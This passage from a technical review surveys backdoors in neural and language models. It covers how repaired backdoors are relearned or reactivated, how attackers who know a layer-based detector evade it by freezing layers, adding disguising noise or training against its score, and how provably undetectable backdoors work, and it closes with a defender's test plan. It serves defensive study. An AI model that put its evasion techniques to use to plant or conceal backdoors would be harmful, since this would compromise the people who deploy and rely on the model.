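The same study also reactivated backdoors by altering each triggered image, without changing the repaired model. An early version of the attack also worked on clean models, so the researchers added a penalty to rule out ordinary adversarial examples. The final version raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean ones. The researchers describe the attack as requiring only queries, but they also used a retrained copy of the repaired model to design the alterations. Alterations designed for one repair had an average ASR of 32.1% on models repaired in other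 ways.

### A repair that moves further away

To explain the fast relearning, Min and colleagues tested mixtures of the backdoored and the repaired weights, along the straight line between them.

When repaired weights were mixed with the backdoored weights, the attack success rate (ASR) for most repairs rose above 20% at some point after the backdoored weights made up half of the mixture. For the model repaired with the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until they made up more than 80%. The usual repairs had apparently left the weights too close to those of the backdoored model, as Wei and colleagues found for ordinary fine-tuning.

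Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), works on a model that has been moved part of the way back towards the backdoor:

$$\min_W\; \mathcal{L}\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W \rVert}\right)$$

Here $W_0$ denotes the backdoored weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. At each step, PAM moves a distance $\rho$ towards the backdoored weights, computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted point, so the gradient counteracts it more strongly.

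On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, PAM reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 2.2%, and relearning raised it to only 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by about 5 points, and the ASR of one attack rose to 14.3% after relearning. The direction of the step seems to matter, because FT-SAM used the same reconstructed triggers and its ASR still reached 92% to 100% after relearning.

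PAM's distance $\rho$ has to be chosen carefully. Against the blended trigger, the ASR after relearning was 33.3% at $\rho = 0.1$ and 2.7% at $\rho = 0.5$. Min and colleagues used different values for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but a defender who doesn't know the attack would have to choose by clean accuracy. PAM also depends on reconstructing the trigger reasonably well, which limits it against attacks whose triggers are hard to reconstruct, as Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They repeated the relearning test on ANP, SAU and a trigger-reconstruction method, and the ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted.

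### Relearning after weight edits

Weight edits to larger models may have the same weakness. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that after fine-pruning or channel Lipschitzness-based pruning, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model regained a high attack success rate (ASR) when trained on as few as 50 poisoned samples. The ASR rose more slowly after a repair that projects directions out of the weights. The researchers conclude that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but they compared the repairs only with an unrepaired model, not with one that had never been backdoored, which would be needed to support that conclusion.

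In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) repaired backdoored LoRA corrections to small language models using NEEDLE, fine-pruning, ANP and several projection methods. They then trained the repaired models and the clean base model on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack success rate was 92% to 100% for most repairs and 0% for the base model. After a second pass, it was 100% for the base model too, so testing only then would have shown no difference between them.

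They also explain why editing one side of a LoRA correction leaves it easy to reactivate. The correction is a product $BA$, in which $A$ condenses a layer's input $z$ into a few numbers and $B$ turns them into an output. A projection can stop $B$ from writing along the backdoor direction $u$, but $A$ still responds to the trigger. The gradient that new poisoned examples produce for the edited matrix $B'$ along $u$ is

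$$u^\top \nabla_{B'} \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)\,(Az)^\top\big]$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. As long as $Az$ carries information about the trigger that is relevant to $u$, training can restore what the projection removed. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, they found such a gradient in all 168 edited matrices, at 27 to 31 times the level expected by chance.

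Projecting out several directions on both sides reduced the ASR after one pass to 0%, the same as for the base model. Fu and Gao argue that a repair that only removes things cannot do better than this, since the base model learns the backdoor by the second pass. A model with a correction trained only on harmless data was harder to poison, with an ASR of 41.7% after two passes. Adding directions from such a correction to the repaired model gave an ASR after two passes of 25% in a test with 12 prompts, but 43% in one with 50 prompts and three training runs.

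## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

The relearning and altered-trigger attacks began after the defender had repaired the model. An attacker who has read about a defence can also prepare for it while building the backdoor. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography since the 1880s, a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a secret key is public. Khilar applies this rule to backdoors by assuming that the attacker knows what the defender computes, which is realistic because most defences are published.

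### What the attacker controls

Attackers can use their knowledge of a defence only through what they control. An attacker who only supplies training data chooses the examples, labels and trigger, but the defender's training run determines which layers change. The attacker may influence the layers indirectly through the choice of trigger, since Zhuang and colleagues found that different triggers had different critical layers, but they can't keep a layer fixed. An attacker who trains the weights can freeze layers, add terms to the loss, retrain some layers afterwards or write values into the weights directly.

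A company that freezes layers while fine-tuning its own model faces an attacker who can tamper only with the data. Someone who repairs a downloaded model usually has to allow for an attacker who trained it. A defence that fails against an attacker who trained the model may still be useful to the company, so researchers should state which kind of attacker they tested it against.

There are three main ways to evade a layer-based defence:

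| Evasion | Why the defence fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using other layers | The behaviour forms where the defender does not freeze, inspect or edit | Harmful training that moved above the frozen layers |
| Spreading the effect | No unit or component stands out enough to be removed | Grond, which uses many ordinary-looking channels |
| Hiding from the measurement | The defender's score looks normal for the parts that matter | The pruning-aware attack, which uses neurons that are active on clean inputs |

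Covering more layers helps only against the first evasion. A defender can respond to the second by removing more of the network, which lowers accuracy, and to the third by measuring something else. An attack can also combine these evasions. Ordinary training on poisoned data can produce the first without any planning, but Grond and the pruning-aware attack both required the attacker to control training.

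### Reading the trigger from weight changes

Khilar tested one defence against attackers of increasing skill, all of whom trained the weights. The defence tries to name part of the trigger without running the suspect model:

1. Run the clean base model on every token $k$ in the vocabulary, after each of five neutral sentence openings. Record the average vector $x_l[k]$ that enters each layer $l$.
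2. Compute $\Delta W$, the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tune. Multiply it by $x_l[k]$ to see how strongly the difference acts on that token.
3. Compare the result with the usual range for that token, using pairs of clean fine-tunes.
4. Take each token's highest score across the scanned parts of the network, and report the top-scoring token that has at least three letters.

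Each scanned layer has two parts, the attention block and the MLP, and the method scores them separately. If $\mathcal{M}_l$ is the set of input matrices in one part, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W^M_l\, x_l[k] \rVert, \qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

where $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token over the clean pairs.

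In an invented example, the token "the" has $\sigma = 5.0$, with a clean mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its score is 0.5, the number of standard deviations above the mean. The token "ledger" has $\sigma = 1.2$, with a clean mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its score is 8. The weight difference acts more strongly on "the", but only the value for "ledger" is unusual. In one real test with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

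Khilar finalised the procedure before building the trigger phrases for the main tests. It scans even-numbered layers from 0 to 8 and skips any part that training left completely unchanged. If nothing in that range has changed, it moves up to the earliest layers that have changed.

| What the attacker did | Models where the method named a trigger token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
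| Left layers 0–5 untouched | 12 of 14 |
| Left layers 0–5 untouched, then trained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left layers 0–12 untouched | 4 of 8 |
| Left layers 0–12 untouched, then disguised the gap | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 2 |

The first result is impressive, but the 14 models shared six trigger phrases, so they are not 14 independent tests. The method did well in the second and third rows because the backdoor still left a trace in layers 6 and 8. Khilar knew this when choosing the scan range, so those rows are weaker evidence than the first.

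In the fifth row, the attacker put the backdoor above the scanned layers and filled the otherwise untouched layers with changes that looked normal in size, so nothing prompted the method to move up. In eight of the 16 models these changes were random noise, which did not weaken the backdoors. In the other eight they came from a real clean fine-tune, and Khilar counts four of those backdoors as lost. Khilar concludes that this evasion destroys the backdoor about half the time, but an attacker can avoid that loss by using noise.

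The last row is the most worrying for a defender because the attacker optimised directly against the published score. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at 88%. The evidence is limited to eight training runs, one for each combination of two trigger phrases and four penalty strengths, but the method failed in all of them.

In each of these eight models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Khilar suggests that reporting the top token from each of the ten scanned parts would have found every trigger. For one of the two phrases, however, the trigger token ranked first in the MLP in layer 12, which is outside the usual scan. Reporting more tokens would also produce more false alarms on clean models, and Khilar did not measure how many.

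### Why choosing layers from the suspect's weights failed

The fixed scan range was left after attackers broke earlier rules that had looked better. Each of those rules used the suspect model's weights to decide where to scan.

The first rule started at the earliest layers that had changed, so when an attacker froze the early layers and the backdoor formed in later ones, the rule started at those later layers. But the attacker could afterwards train the frozen layers on clean data. The rule then chose those harmless layers and found none of ten triggers.

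The second rule ignored layers that had changed much less than in clean fine-tunes. Filler of a normal size made it fail in all eight models tested, and longer training on clean data made it fail in three of four cases. It also failed when nobody was trying to evade it. A model trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate changed so little in every layer that the rule ignored them all. Collecting more clean fine-tunes weakened the rule, because its threshold depended on the smallest change among them.

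The third rule compared each layer's change with the typical change in the same suspect model. It still worked after the attacker had trained the frozen layers on clean data for up to eight passes, though the margin was only 4% in the closest case. Based on the trend, Khilar expects it to fail if that training lasts two to four times as long. Like the other rules, it detected nothing when the attacker left layers 0–12 untouched and then disguised the gap.

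These rules have the same weakness. The size of a layer's weight change depends on all of its training, so an attacker can influence which layers the defender examines by adding harmless training to a layer without changing the backdoor. A fixed range of layers removes that influence, but an attacker who knows the range can avoid those layers.

When Khilar extended the scan to layer 20, it still found none of the triggers hidden above layer 12. In one of those models, a scan of only layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked a trigger token first. The wider scan missed it because clean models produce scores up to 16 times higher in some layers than in others, so noise in one layer can exceed the signal in another. Dividing each layer's scores by its usual noise reduced the successes on ordinary backdoors from eight of eight to three of eight.

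### Backdoors that blend in with clean examples

An attacker who controls only the training data cannot train against a score in this way, but can still choose examples that make a backdoor harder to detect. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested defences that assume poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate groups in a network's final features. These defences train a network on the suspect data, remove the smaller group and train again.

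Qi and colleagues suggest that the groups separate because the network learns to rely on the trigger alone. They left some triggered images with their correct labels, so that the trigger alone no longer determined the label. They also used weaker, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and the full trigger only when attacking the trained network. They made two attacks this way, one with a blended pattern and one with patches, and compared them with six older attacks on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE was the strongest of the four defences they tried.

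| | Six older attacks | New blended attack | New patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation score (0 to 1) | 0.26–0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Poisoned images that SPECTRE removed | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |
| ASR without a defence | 89–99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| ASR after SPECTRE and retraining | 0.8–7.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

Clean accuracy was above 91% in all these cases. The attacker had no control over training and used only 150 mislabelled images, plus 150 or 300 correctly labelled ones.

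The blended attack became weaker when it was made harder to detect. Without any correctly labelled triggered images, its ASR before defence was 89.0%, and SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison. With 450 such images, SPECTRE removed none of the poison, but the ASR before defence fell to 56.5%. Both attacks became much easier to detect when the attacker used about 1,000 wrongly labelled images. Even in the main tests, a classifier trained on images labelled as poisoned or clean could find a difference between the two groups. It is an open question whether poisoned data alone can remove this difference completely.

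### Following an input through the layers

The new attacks reduced separation in the final features, but somewhere in the network a triggered image of a dog still has to change from looking like a dog to looking like the target class. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect that change by following each input through all the layers.

At layer $l$, their detector sorts a set of clean images by distance from the input $x$. It then finds the position $K_l(x)$ of the first image that belongs to the class the network finally predicts. A value of 1 means the nearest image is from that class. The total movement from layer to layer is

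$$\text{CTD}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N-1} |K_{l+1}(x) - K_l(x)|$$

Suppose a normal image has positions 1, 1, 2 and 1 at four layers, and a triggered image has 40, 35, 10 and 1. Both end up next to the predicted class, but the normal image moves 2 positions in total and the triggered image moves 39.

An earlier version called TED looked for unusual paths among all classes together. Against the attacks by Qi and colleagues, a path that was odd for the target class could still look normal for some other class. TED-LaST therefore has a separate detector for each predicted class. It also gives more weight to layers where the class is clearly separate from the others:

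$$\text{weight of layer } l = \frac{q_l - q_{\text{worst}}}{q_{\text{best}} - q_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $q_l$ measures how well the predicted class separates from the rest at layer $l$, and $q_{\text{best}}$ and $q_{\text{worst}}$ are its highest and lowest values across the layers. The best layer for a class gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the F1 score from 69.4% to 93.7% for the blended attack and from 79.3% to 92.9% for the patch attack. The F1 score combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Mo and colleagues also combined the same techniques with triggers that had several target classes. The F1 score was 87.9% for the most complicated version on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on a set of larger photographs with 100 classes.

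These scores come from tests in which half of the inputs had a trigger. For the blended attack, they imply that the detector caught about 93% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged about 6% of clean ones. If only one input in 1,000 had a trigger, the same detector would wrongly flag about 64 clean inputs for every triggered one it caught. It would then be more useful for choosing inputs to examine than for blocking them automatically.

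TED-LaST needs 200 correctly labelled clean images per class, and it does not repair the network. Mo and colleagues tested it against stronger combinations of known attacks, but not against an attacker who trains the network to give triggered images a normal-looking path through the layers. TED-LaST bases the weight it gives each layer on the suspect network's activations, so an attacker who controls training might be able to change those weights, much as Khilar's attackers changed which layers the early rules selected.

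### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Results from cryptography suggest that some backdoors will escape every practical detector. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved two such results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

The first uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but forging one without the key is believed to be infeasible. An attacker can add a signature check to any classifier so that it misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. Someone who can examine the program might still notice the check.

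The second result covers a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a trained layer on top of a layer of random features. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered network from an untampered one if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Khilar identifies these problems as continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, which both involve finding hidden structure in data that look random.

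These proofs don't cover every network or every backdoor, but Khilar cites later work that extends similar results to pretrained image networks. Khilar also cites a result for some deep networks that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Therefore, no general method for examining weights is guaranteed to find every backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some tasks, a defender can stop a backdoor without finding it. The proof uses ideas related to random self-reducibility, which a task has if the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs.

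A simple example is a model that should multiply a number by 3 and give the remainder after division by 101. The attacker has made it answer wrongly for the number 20. Instead of submitting 20, the defender picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 57, and submits 57 and 77. The correct answers are 70 and 29. Because $77 - 57 = 20$, the answer for 20 is

$$29 - 70 = -41 \equiv 60 \pmod{101}$$

This is right, since $3 \times 20 = 60$. Each submitted number is random on its own, so the attacker cannot arrange for it to be the trigger. If the model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, the defender's answer is wrong with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, even for the trigger.

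The methods of Goldwasser and colleagues don't need the weights, so it makes no difference which layers carry the backdoor. Their guarantee comes from the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change. Relying on that structure is also their main limitation, because nobody has a comparable formula for recognising a dog in a photograph or writing a helpful reply.

### Why poisoned data may be different

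The undetectable backdoors above require an attacker who builds the model or controls its random numbers. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who acts only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot achieve the same kind of secrecy.

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. To install a backdoor with poisoned data, the attacker needs examples from which ordinary training can learn $V$. A defender who has as many examples, labelled by whether they contain a trigger, can run the same training and learn $V$ too. If the backdoor fails to activate on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and activates wrongly on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of others, the defender's copy $V'$ satisfies

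$$\Pr[V'(x) \neq V(x)] \leq \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

For instance, if 1,000 examples install a backdoor with error rates of 2% and 1%, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can recognise its triggers with an error rate of at most 2%. The poisoned model cannot learn a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the input. As the number of examples grew, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Another rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, and both stayed at chance.

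The theorem has narrow conditions. It excludes attackers who tamper with the weights, the starting values or the random numbers, as well as poisoned inputs optimised for the backdoor. The training examples must also come from the same distribution as the inputs used to measure the attack, so the theorem doesn't cover the attacks by Qi and colleagues, which use a weaker trigger in training than at test time.

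The result also assumes that the defender already has enough triggered examples, and getting them is usually the hardest part. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting or removing a backdoor. Still, it explains why the impossibility proofs need not apply to a company that trains on customers' data. Khilar regards the 14 successes as a practical example of Kaneko's argument. The attackers who defeated Khilar's method went beyond poisoning data by controlling which layers changed or what the training optimised.

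### Lee and colleagues' five checks

The theory rules out some guarantees, but a defender still has to measure how well a particular defence works. Lee and colleagues propose five checks, based on the failures in their experiments with harmful fine-tuning.

| Check | Failure that prompted it |
|---|---|
| Tell the attacker how the defence works | Freezing and weight repair both ended with no refusals under an informed attack |
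| Report results over a range of attack sizes | In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing worked with 5 harmful examples and failed with 100 |
| Test harmless inputs too | One repair restored 98% of refusals but also refused 66% of harmless requests |
| Compare with a matched control | Shrinking an update worked as well as a more elaborate repair |
| Give the defender a warning sign | A detector flagged 3 of 14 failed repairs |

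The fourth check can change the explanation for a result. Lee and colleagues tested a repair that keeps only the part of a weight update that lies in a supposedly safe subspace. Against an attacker who had spread the update, the repair restored refusals to 94–98%, but shrinking the whole update to the same size, without choosing a subspace, gave the same result. The choice of subspace did matter against one ordinary attack, where the repair restored refusals to 88–96% and shrinking restored them to only 48–78%.

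### A test plan for freezing layers

The five checks can be turned into a plan for testing a freezing defence against backdoors. Suppose a company fine-tunes a trusted 32-layer chat model on customers' data and wants to freeze layers 9 to 22. It should choose these layers, and decide what counts as success, before anyone builds the test triggers. The company then trains five versions on each poisoned dataset:

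| Version | Layers frozen | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | None | Whether the attack works at all |
| Defence | 9–22 | How much freezing helps |
| Lower control | 0–13 | Whether the position matters |
| Upper control | 18–31 | Whether the position matters |
| Shorter training | None | Whether learning less would help as much |

Both controls freeze 14 layers, as the defence does, and some of those layers are the same, so the company should add controls that leave only a few layers trainable. Lee and colleagues found that training only the lowest four layers reduced refusals to between 0% and 32% in all six of their models. Training only the highest four had a similar effect in five of them.

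The last version stops training once the model has learned the customer's task as well as the defended model has. If its ASR is equally low, freezing may have helped only by slowing all learning. Simple alternatives can also work well. When Khilar used recovered trigger tokens to edit the weights of six models, the average ASR fell from 100% to 10%. Deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced it to 5%, with slightly better clean accuracy.

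The number of poisoned examples should range from a few to more than a customer could plausibly supply, for example 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250 and 1,000. The company should vary the amount of clean data separately, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. It should also include longer training runs, since a freeze may only delay the backdoor. Testing one trigger with seven amounts, five versions and three training runs per combination requires 105 runs. To reduce this, the company could start with three amounts, then add others near the point where the defence starts to fail.

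A low attack success rate is evidence for a defence only if the same attack succeeds without the defence on the same data. Lee and colleagues could not assess freezing in OLMo-2-13B with 5 or 10 harmful examples because the attack failed even without freezing. The number of test prompts also matters, because if none of 100 triggered prompts succeeds, the true rate could still be about 3%.

The following results are invented to show how to read such a test. Each figure is an ASR, and the control column gives the lower of the two controls.

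| Poisoned examples | Unrestricted | Defence | Better control | Shorter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2% | 55% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 35% | 92% | 95% |
| 250 | 100% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Here the position of the frozen layers matters. The defence protects well against a few bad examples but would not stop a customer who can supply 250. An average over the three rows would hide this, so the company should report the largest number of bad examples at which the defence still meets its target.

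In every run, the company should also test ordinary behaviour on the customer's task, general knowledge, refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. It should measure how often the hidden behaviour appears without the trigger, because a general loss of refusals is a different failure from a backdoor. If a program grades the answers, a second grader is worthwhile. Lee and colleagues used a search for refusal phrases and a safety classifier, which disagreed on about 11% of 91,090 answers.

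The attacker in this test should know which layers are frozen and have a copy of the starting model. They can try different triggers and mixtures of examples on that copy, then submit the most effective dataset to a new training run. They should not be able to change the loss or the weights during that run, because the company controls both. If the starting model came from someone else, the company needs a separate test in which the attacker trains the starting model and may hide a backdoor in the layers the company will freeze.

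The company will not know the real trigger after deployment, so it also needs a measurable warning sign. It could add a harmless trigger of its own to a copy of the customer's data and run the same training with the same layers frozen. If the model learns that trigger from 25 examples, the company should not rely on the freeze to stop 25 similar examples from an attacker. A different trigger might still get through even if the model doesn't learn this one, so the company should try several kinds.
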